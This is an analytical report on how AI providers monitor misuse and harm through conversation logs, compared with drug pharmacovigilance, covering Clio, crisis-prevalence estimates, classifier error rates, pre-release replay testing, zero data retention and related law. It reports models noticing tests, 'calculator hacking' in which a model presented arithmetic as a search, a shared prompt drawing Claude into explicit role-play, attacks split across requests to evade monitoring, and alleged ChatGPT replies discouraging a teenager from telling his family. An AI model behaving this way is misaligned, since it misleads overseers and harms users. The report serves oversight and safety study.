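When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they turn off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace a result to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases they found this way. In the first, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that somebody was running the accounts together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In the second, a network used one elaborate prompt across many accounts to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

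Nobody would have reported the keyword spam, because it had not harmed any users. Anthropic's staff could search conversations that had given no one cause for concern.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it did not know what to look for. After releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. Before the American elections that year, it examined conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

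Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds only patterns across many conversations and is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. Spontaneous reporting is better at catching rare cases, because three good reports of an unusual reaction can be enough to start an investigation. Clio could easily place three alarming conversations among a million in a large group with a harmless title, so a provider has to rely on classifiers that examine each conversation separately to catch them.

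### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies that three outside groups ran with the tool in spring 2026, with Anthropic's permission: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations, which the researchers could not read. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations people gave Claude consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

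The pilot also exposed a weakness in this kind of measurement. Claude answers every question a researcher sets, even if a conversation contains nothing relevant. If asked what went wrong, it will report a problem even in an ordinary conversation, which then ends up in a group that describes a problem. The instructions for writing group descriptions also slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore strongly advises in its appendix against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions, unless "nothing notable" is a possible answer or a separate classifier has already selected the conversations.

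These mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but people in WildChat write more casually than Claude's users. Some questions that worked there produced misleading groups in the real data, and Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected bad wording had distorted the results.

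### How many users show signs of crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains estimates that no reporting system could have produced. They concern how often ChatGPT users write things that suggest a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into numbers of people, on the basis of roughly 800 million weekly users:

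| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows cannot be added together.

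To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had mental health clinicians review them, and measured how often users' conversations fit them. It calls the results initial estimates that may change substantially as its methods, definitions and users change. The article does not give the number of conversations examined or the detection system's error rates, which makes the estimates hard for others to check.

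The figures also do not show how much harm ChatGPT does. People had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some would have written about them elsewhere. Rofecoxib posed the same difficulty because people also have heart attacks without it. Researchers would need the rate of suicidal thoughts among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, whom OpenAI's logs don't cover.

A provider can measure its own model's behaviour more directly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, reduced undesired responses in real traffic by 65% for conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found smaller reductions, of 39% to 52%. The comparisons used different older models and conversations, so the gap doesn't mean the automated figures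 are wrong. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses, which suggests that there is no perfectly clear standard for a classifier to meet.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had stayed the same, that would now be about 1.35 million people a week. Neither that update nor the May article on safety summaries gave new shares.

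### Why a rare event is hard to count

Two error rates determine how well a classifier can count. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations show a certain sign, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In a million conversations it would produce these results:

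| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sign absent | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.59% of conversations, nearly six times the true share, and only 15% of its flags are correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

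An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them. If *p* is the true share, *q* the flagged share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then the flags consist of the real cases caught plus the false alarms:

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With the numbers above, *p* = (0.005895 − 0.005) / 0.895 = 0.001, which is the correct 0.1%.

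Now suppose the specificity is really 99.4%, but the analyst still believes it is 99.5%. The classifier raises 5,994 false alarms instead of 4,995, and the flagged share rises to 0.69%. The formula then gives (0.006894 − 0.005) / 0.895, or about 0.21%, so the estimate has roughly doubled although users' behavior has not changed. If the specificity is really 99.6%, the formula gives about −0.01%, and a negative share is impossible.

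The estimate is fragile because almost all conversations are harmless. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate, applied to 999,000 harmless conversations, changes the number of flagged conversations by about 1,000, as many as there are real cases. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the classifier catches only 80% of cases, the corrected estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.09%.

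Analysts would have to label about 19,000 harmless conversations to measure a specificity of 99.5% to within a tenth of a point, and as the example shows, that is still not precise enough. Specificity can also change with the traffic. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If a classifier wrongly flags a tenth of résumé requests, and these grow from 1% to 2% of all conversations in a month when graduating students look for jobs, its specificity falls by about a tenth of a point. The corrected estimate of an unrelated danger would then double.

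A better method, which doesn't require knowing the specificity, is to have people check the flags. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 5,895 flagged conversations, they should find about 153 real cases. Correctly flagged cases would then make up 15.3% of 0.59%, or 0.09%, of all conversations. Dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives a prevalence of 0.1%, with a range of roughly 0.09% to 0.11% from sampling error.

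The sensitivity is then the main uncertainty, and it is slow to measure. Only 100 of the 994,105 unflagged conversations are real cases, so a reviewer who picked them at random would read about 10,000 to find one. Clio offers a less laborious way to look for the kinds of harm that classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags for each group of conversations. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about extremely sexual and violent novels, but only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable, and the ratings came from Claude, although they agreed fairly well with human ratings in a separate test. But if a classifier catches only 31% of some kind of harm and the analyst assumes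 90%, the estimate will be about a third of the true figure.

OpenAI's lowest estimate is 0.07% of weekly users, and false alarms alone would exceed that at a specificity of 99.9%. Counting by user adds to the problem because each message is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, about 1% of people who send 100 messages in a week will be wrongly flagged at least once. OpenAI may well have corrected for this, but the article does not describe how.

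Missed cases are a worse problem for drug regulators. The median under-reporting rate of 94% is equivalent to a classifier sensitivity of 6%, and measuring it takes a special study. An AI provider can measure its classifiers' sensitivity at any time if it has kept the conversations and is allowed to have people read some of them.

### Trying a new model on old conversations

Logs can also help a provider predict how a model will behave before its release. OpenAI introduced one method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes it in detail. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then search the replies for new kinds of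 bad behaviour and count the known kinds. After the release, the same graders examine real traffic so the company can check its forecast.

An AI company can run a new model on logged requests without exposing any users to it, whereas a drug company would have to give its new drug to last year's patients to do the equivalent. The logs also include the ordinary and unexpected requests that test designers tend to leave out.

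Models also often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of conventional test material as tests.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models of the GPT-5 series. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might be forecast at 15 or about 7. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least that factor after a release, replay predicted the direction of the change for 12 of 13. OpenAI's usual method, which tests each model on prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right for 7.

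Replay did less well against a simple baseline, the assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, Replay's forecasts were closer than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The baseline was hard to beat because many rates had barely moved. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these are the cases a company most needs to know about before a release.

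Replay badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", OpenAI's term for using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. It predicted the behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce. They also found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have discovered the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But they ran that search after the release, and it concerned only one fairly common behaviour.

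Replaying past conversations is harder when the model uses tools, because a model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and a store of past responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had all three, a separate model could barely distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

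OpenAI does not expect replaying old conversations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If 900 million people each sent ten messages a week, a behaviour at that rate would occur 45,000 times a week. Replay also generates only one reply in each conversation, so it cannot show what the user would have done next. Old conversations cannot reflect the different things people ask of a more capable model.

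Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. With 100,000 public WildChat conversations in place of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions of which of two models would behave better were still correct more often than chance would predict.

### How logs compare with reports and with Sentinel

Logs are clearly better than spontaneous reports on two of the five tests, the denominator (how many people were exposed) and the detail of exposure. OpenAI can estimate the share of its weekly users who show signs of crisis, and it can use those users' exact words to test the next model.

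Logs have a more limited advantage in capturing harmful events, because a harmful exchange may be in the log but somebody still has to find it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, written mostly by Google employees, argues that complaints and other reactive signals are unlikely to be enough for monitoring AI in health. That seems right when a fluent answer gives a wrong dose, since the user may never notice the error. The argument is less persuasive for harms that leave no trace in the text, because a complaint may be the only evidence of them.

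Anthropic could remove a spam network without asking anyone, but having logs does not oblige a reluctant provider to act.

AI companies' logs have less of an advantage over Sentinel, the FDA's system for searching insurance and hospital records, than over drug reports. Sentinel's denominator is better in one respect, because insurers can identify individual patients. AI companies count accounts, and one person may have several accounts or a family may share one.

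Logs still record exposure in more detail. They are also better for finding patterns nobody specified in advance, whereas Sentinel's analysts usually have to choose the event first.

Sentinel has the advantage of recording what happened to people, such as bleeding in patients on dabigatran and warfarin. An AI provider could in principle run a cleaner comparison than the FDA's by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model. This would remove the differences between patients that made the FDA's first dabigatran study unreliable. But the provider would still be comparing only what the two groups typed afterwards, and a person admitted to hospital may stop typing, so the logs might not show the admission.

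## How much use do privacy rules and retention contracts hide?

The methods in the previous section only work on conversations the provider has kept. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider discards a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, so its staff cannot later read them, sort them by topic or replay them to a new model. Some business customers have such contracts, but ordinary ChatGPT users do not. Outsiders cannot tell how much use this hides. Neither OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) nor Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the share of traffic under ZDR.

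In 2026 both companies began to offer customer-held storage, in which logs stay in the customer's cloud account and the provider's software scans them there. The scans should help providers catch cyberattacks but will do little to reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, such as a wrong dose of painkillers.

### What a ZDR contract covers

Other companies build products on OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their software send requests directly. OpenAI normally keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and the logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. A customer who wants zero data retention (ZDR) must get OpenAI's approval and accept additional requirements.

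Even then, only 13 of the 28 endpoints OpenAI lists are eligible for ZDR. An endpoint is an address to which software sends a particular kind of request. Most of the ineligible endpoints store something for later use, such as uploaded files, saved conversations or training jobs, and several keep it until the customer deletes it. A hospital with a ZDR contract could therefore leave patients' documents on OpenAI's servers if its programmers used the endpoint for files. Even with eligible endpoints, OpenAI may hold encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests.

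US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans the images and files that customers submit. If a classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's contract.

OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers after giving them written notice. It may then store their content on its own servers, encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires it. It may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

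Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's real-time classifiers, usage rules and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including that of customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, a provider can still block a dangerous request or suspend an account, but it cannot review the text a week later.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls exclude Free, Plus, Go and Pro users. ZDR therefore doesn't affect the estimates of users in crisis, nor does it apply if the man with toothache asks his question in an ordinary ChatGPT account. If he asks a pharmacy's assistant that runs on the same model under a ZDR contract, OpenAI keeps neither the question nor the dangerous answer. The pharmacy may keep both, but it probably has less experience searching for such errors.

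### How far the gap could distort an estimate

Zero data retention (ZDR) removes conversations from the provider's records, but the provider can still count total use, the denominator of an incident rate. OpenAI collects account details, usage statistics and billing information, so it knows how many requests a customer sent but not how many went wrong.

Let *h* be the share of conversations hidden from the provider, *v* the rate of some harm in the visible conversations and *u* the rate in the hidden ones. The overall rate is:

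(1 − *h*) × *v* + *h* × *u*

Suppose 20% of conversations are hidden and the harm occurs in 0.1% of the rest. If it never occurs in the hidden conversations, the overall rate is 0.08%. If it is ten times as common there, the overall rate is 0.28%. Real-time flags give the provider some idea of the rate in hidden conversations, but only for the kinds of harm its classifiers look for, and it cannot check those flags against the deleted text.

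Even if half of all harmful exchanges took place under ZDR, the provider would have a record of the other half, whereas in the median study only 6% of drug reactions reached a reporting system. But hospitals, banks and law firms are probably overrepresented among ZDR customers, since Anthropic says the customers who found retention hardest to accept were often in regulated industries. A provider could therefore have excellent data on how students write essays with a model and almost none on how doctors use it. A drug regulator would face a similar problem if every cancer ward stopped sending reports.

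### Why checking one request at a time misses some misuse

A person planning a cyberattack can divide the work into requests that each look ordinary. Axios quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask either question.

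Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and an attack takes ten requests, each four times as common from attackers as from other users. After one such request, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are 4 to a million, so a classifier that flagged every account at those odds would flag about 250,000 innocent ones for each attacker. If the ten requests were independent evidence, the odds after all ten would be 4¹⁰ to a million, or about 1 to 1, which easily justifies a closer look. Real requests are not independent, since an honest engineer who makes one of these requests is likely to make the others, so the evidence builds up more slowly.

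A provider could store a running score for each account and delete the text, but a score reflects only what the classifier was measuring when the request arrived. If investigators learn in October that attackers have been using a certain phrase, they cannot search for it in September's scores. Attackers can also spread the ten requests over ten accounts. To connect the accounts, the provider needs a feature they share, often the wording of the requests. Anthropic found one role-play network because its accounts shared a prompt.

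Keeping the text for a limited time helps only against attackers who send their requests close together. Someone who sends one of the ten requests every twelve days never has more than three on record in any 30-day period, so the odds never rise above 64 in a million. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how long a period its software analyses, or argued that 30 days was the right length of time to keep data.

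### The dispute over retention in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, and began keeping all prompts to these models and their responses for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode earlier zero data retention (ZDR) agreements and also applied when customers used the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log any access by its staff. Customers with ZDR could keep it for older models.

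Many customers objected. A bank, for example, must name any supplier that stores its data to its own clients, write that supplier into its contracts and audit it. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the decision would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

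OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August. In PSP, automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text but the customer holds the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff would receive only the category and severity of an alert. The company said it designed PSP so it could continue to offer ZDR.

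On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also leaves the data in the customer's cloud account. It worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including a group of eight from an association of large American banks and other critical companies. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

The temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with the risk report. For those customers, Anthropic gave up the retention it had called essential a few weeks earlier, before it had a replacement ready. It kept its real-time classifiers and the right to withdraw the arrangement if customers misused it. It also limited the offer to customers' own internal applications, with separate terms for some products built on Claude. It extended the offer to Fable 5.2 when it released that model in November. Anthropic may have judged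 that vetted businesses presented less risk than the public, but it has not said how many received ZDR.

Both systems are now in use, though neither is available to everyone. OpenAI began introducing PSP on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, and its developer documentation now cites an appendix to the paper on the terms that apply when OpenAI withdraws ZDR. Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS to eligible customers on 23 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), EFS works on platforms including Anthropic's own and the Amazon and Google clouds, and Microsoft's cloud will follow. The 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise customers, as Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy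 changed* explained in September.

On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts from OpenAI even while its models process them. iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that Private Inference relies on confidential computing, in which calculations run in an isolated hardware environment with verifiable controls on access. Apple uses a similar approach for Siri requests handled in the cloud.

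### What the provider can still see

EFS requires customers to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but in their own storage. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic software run by the cloud company carries out "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored text. A suspicious pattern triggers an alert to both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the conversations. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes the customer's alert as a "Safety Case" with the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security staff look up the transcripts, judge them, and report back to Anthropic.

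PSP apparently stores less. Convective, citing OpenAI's implementation guide, writes that the system saves a prompt and its response only if a classifier refers them or a sampling rule selects them. It then encrypts the record and places it in the customer's storage for 30 days, while OpenAI keeps an index but no copy. A classifier may have no reason to refer the ordinary-looking questions that make up an attack in small steps. If the sampling rule selected one request in ten, an attack of ten such requests would leave one on record on average. OpenAI may refer doubtful requests generously to avoid this, but its customers would then have to store more innocent text.

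The table shows how the arrangements differ for the provider:

| Can the provider ... | Ordinary retention | ZDR | Customer-held storage with scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| check each request as it arrives? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| count requests? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| connect requests made days apart? | Yes, usually within 30 days | Not from their text | Its software can, if the text is stored |
| learn what kind of problem a system flagged? | Yes | Yes, for single requests | Yes, for single requests and patterns |
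| have its staff read the text? | Yes, under its access rules | No, except suspected abuse images | Only if the customer shares it |
| search old conversations for a new kind of harm? | Yes | No | Only by changing the scanning software |
| replay old conversations to a new model? | Yes, if its terms allow it | No | No, because the data is for safety monitoring only |

### Does customer-held storage preserve both privacy and safety?

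Anthropic describes EFS as combining the privacy of ZDR with state-of-the-art safeguards for detecting misuse. That description is plausible for stolen passwords and runaway software agents, because the customer wants to catch them as much as the provider does. The customer's staff may also be better at recognising misuse than the provider's. For example, a bank's security team would know that it had hired someone to test its defences, while an Anthropic reviewer would see only an attempt to break into a bank.

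The customer's interests are different when the suspect is one of its own managers or the company itself. The provider still receives an alert, which OpenAI says it can use to decide whether to act. But it would have to suspend a paying customer based on a category and a severity score, without reading the evidence. Most flags for rare events can be false, as the previous section showed for single conversations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* observed in August that OpenAI had explained little about false positives beyond saying that customers could appeal and share information if they wished. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, includes appeals among the challenges of such designs.

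The provider also depends on the customer to learn whether its alerts were correct. With ordinary logs, its own reviewers can read a sample of flagged conversations and calculate how many were flagged correctly. Under EFS, the customer's staff do this, and they may answer late, apply a different standard or prefer not to tell a supplier that an employee tried to write malware. This could lead to under-reporting, as in pharmacovigilance. Anthropic would at least know how many alerts it had sent and how many customers had answered, whereas a drug regulator doesn't know how many side effects doctors leave unreported.

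Unexpected harms are a bigger problem. Anthropic says its software looks for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons work, and for stolen or leaked login details. An answer that gives the wrong painkiller dose is neither, so the scan isn't designed to flag it. Tamkin and colleagues could run Clio on conversations without knowing what they would find, and could read enough of them to check its summaries. Nobody at Anthropic can do that with text in a customer's account. For unexpected harms, the provider therefore learns little more from customer-held storage than it does under ZDR.

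Dividing the records among customers also makes rare errors harder to notice. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and fifty companies each have 20,000 conversations a month. Together they will see about ten cases a month, but each company will average one every five months. The chance that any of them sees three or more in a given month is only about 6%, whereas a provider with all the logs would see that many almost every month. Drug regulators collect reports in one database because three doctors in different cities may each have seen one case.

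The FDA's Sentinel System overcomes much of the same difficulty by combining summary results from many insurers and hospitals. In principle, an AI provider could send a new question about painkiller doses to every customer's storage and receive only counts. EFS already has the scanning software, but Anthropic presents it as a tool for detecting serious misuse, and the banks and hospitals that helped design it might not welcome broader questions. Text that customers delete after 30 days would also be little help in studying harms that develop slowly, which Sentinel can study with years of insurance claims.

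Customers have to trust software they did not write. It must decrypt the stored text to read it, so the promise that Anthropic cannot see the content depends on what the software sends back. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but thinks it is hard for customers to verify. Confidential computing may help, because the hardware can produce a cryptographic statement of which program it is running, which customers can compare with a version that experts have inspected. Experts would have to inspect the program again after every update, and Tetali also lists software updates among the unsolved problems.

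### What data-protection law allows

Neither European nor American privacy law requires zero data retention (ZDR) or sets a 30-day limit. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, not to use it later in an incompatible way, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. A provider that stores conversations to detect attacks must therefore be able to justify how long it keeps them, and it cannot keep them for years in case they turn out to be useful.

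The rule on purposes affects the search for unexpected harms more than the search for attacks. If a provider has kept conversations to catch hackers and now wants to study wrong medical answers, it needs consent, a law that permits the study, or a good argument that the two purposes are compatible. To make that argument under Article 6 of the GDPR, it must consider the link between the purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for users, and safeguards such as encryption. The GDPR has looser rules for statistics and research, so the provider has a better case if it uses a tool like Clio, which shows analysts only group descriptions, than if a reviewer reads the conversations.

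An AI company also cannot simply use its business customers' data to research model errors. When a hospital sends a patient's notes to a model, for example, the hospital is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the AI company is its "processor", which follows the hospital's instructions. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that decides to use the data for its own purposes counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal justification.

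Article 9 is even stricter about health data, which includes anything that reveals a person's state of health. The toothache question counts as health data because it shows that a particular user is in pain and taking medicine. Companies may process such data only if a listed exception applies. For a consumer chatbot, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which a user can withdraw.

American law depends more on who holds the data. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the "business associates" that handle patient data for them. It doesn't cover a question the man types into his own chatbot account, although state laws and the provider's published promises may. If a hospital uses the same model for patient records, the provider signs a business associate agreement and may use the records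 only as that agreement and the rule permit. HIPAA doesn't forbid the provider from storing them. OpenAI lets customers with a suitable agreement process patient data on eligible endpoints, even in some arrangements where OpenAI retains the text.

### How health data reaches drug regulators

Drug-safety reports contain health data too, but lawmakers have written exceptions for them. Article 9 of the GDPR permits processing that is necessary for public health, including to ensure "high standards of quality and safety" in medicines and medical devices. This exception needs a basis in EU or national law, which the EU's pharmacovigilance legislation provides by requiring manufacturers to record suspected reactions and send them to EudraVigilance. The manufacturer does not need the patient's consent. If the patient later asks the manufacturer to delete the report, Article 17 allows it to refuse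 as far as it needs the data for drug safety.

HIPAA has a similar exception. Under section 164.512(b) of the privacy rule, a doctor may give patient information to the FDA, and to the manufacturer of an FDA-regulated product for activities related to its safety. These activities include adverse-event reports, recalls and surveillance after a product goes on sale. The doctor needs no authorisation from the patient but should normally disclose only the minimum necessary. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so it removes a legal obstacle without solving under-reporting.

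AI companies have no equivalent exception for general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot is not a medicine, and it counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The maker of an approved diagnostic program can therefore rely on provisions that a chatbot provider cannot, even if far more people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. Article 9 introduces medicines and devices with the words "such as", so European lawmakers could create a similar basis for monitoring AI systems without rewriting the GDPR. Until they do, a provider that discovers a pattern of dangerous medical answers has less legal freedom to examine it than a drug company has to examine reports of side effects.

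The periods for keeping evidence differ even more. EU rules require a manufacturer to keep its safety data on a medicine while the medicine is authorised and for at least ten years afterwards. Anthropic normally deletes conversations with its most capable models soon after 30 days. If a patient falls ill two years after taking a drug, investigators can still find the earlier reports, but a chatbot company would usually have deleted a conversation from the week the patient took it.

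The difference is partly reasonable, because a drug report is a short form written for the regulator, and it can identify the patient by initials or an age. A conversation can contain anything, including other people's secrets, and the user did not write it as evidence. In the debate about AI logs, Anthropic also names drug-safety reports among the documents that some customers allow only their own trained staff to see.

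### When a court orders a company to keep conversations

Courts can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and later argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around the paper's paywall might delete the evidence of it. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but under the order it had to keep conversations that millions of people believed were gone.

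The order applied to consumer ChatGPT accounts and to API customers without ZDR. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but the dispute over existing ones continued. The court later told OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 a district judge upheld that decision.

These additional records were of no use for finding harms. OpenAI stored them separately under a legal hold and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access them, and only to meet legal obligations. A provider can therefore have a complete record that its safety researchers are not allowed to open.

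API customers with ZDR were exempt, and OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that systems like Private Inference would extend this protection to all their users, since a provider cannot be subpoenaed for text it cannot read. Investigators would lose the same evidence. If the man with toothache took the dangerous dose and sued, the only copies of the answer might be on his phone and in the pharmacy's logs.

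## What happens when the harm occurs outside the conversation?

A provider that keeps every conversation still learns little about what its users do afterwards. Its logs record exposure to the chatbot but usually not the outcome, whereas a drug report starts with an injury and an assessor then looks for the cause. The families, doctors and fraud victims who know the outcome often don't know that a chatbot was involved. Their reports can supply some of the missing outcomes, but under-reporting and publicity skew them, as they do drug reports.

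### How outcomes get lost

If the man with toothache closes the chat, takes the tablets and dies, his account becomes inactive, but so do the accounts of people who got bored or switched to a competitor. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users left in a given month, 9 million accounts would become inactive. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 6,750 users would die by suicide in that month even if the chatbot had no effect. Fewer than one in a thousand of the inactive accounts would belong to them, and OpenAI could not tell which ones from inactivity alone.

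Harm can occur weeks after the relevant exchange. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life on 30 March and died by suicide 23 days later. They also allege that three months of conversations about philosophy had reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. Before that he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework and hobbies. If a provider deleted conversations after 30 days, the 30 March exchange would have been gone months before the family announced the lawsuit.

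Effects that take years to appear are even harder to connect to a conversation. A trainee doctor who lets a chatbot work out every diagnosis may never learn to do it herself, and may make a mistake on a ward five years later as a result. Meanwhile, the provider sees only that she asks more questions every month. *The Watchtower Imperative* presents this erosion of professional judgement as a risk that follows from research on mental offloading, but acknowledges that nobody has systematically documented it in people at the start of their careers.

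### What the logs held in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), contains an unusually detailed public account of what a provider's systems recorded before a death. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. No court has ruled on these claims.

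According to the parents, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and flagged 377 for self-harm. It rated the probability above 50% for 181 of these and above 90% for 23. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that their son was 16, and by March he was using it for nearly four hours a day. An image he uploaded on the night of his death received a self-harm score of 0%, although months of earlier conversations made its meaning clear.

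If OpenAI's staff had reviewed only messages that scored above 90%, they would have had 23 to read. The tenfold rise in weekly flags was probably a better warning than any single score. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises the plaintiffs' related argument that OpenAI evaluated the model almost entirely with single prompts, while the danger developed over long conversations.

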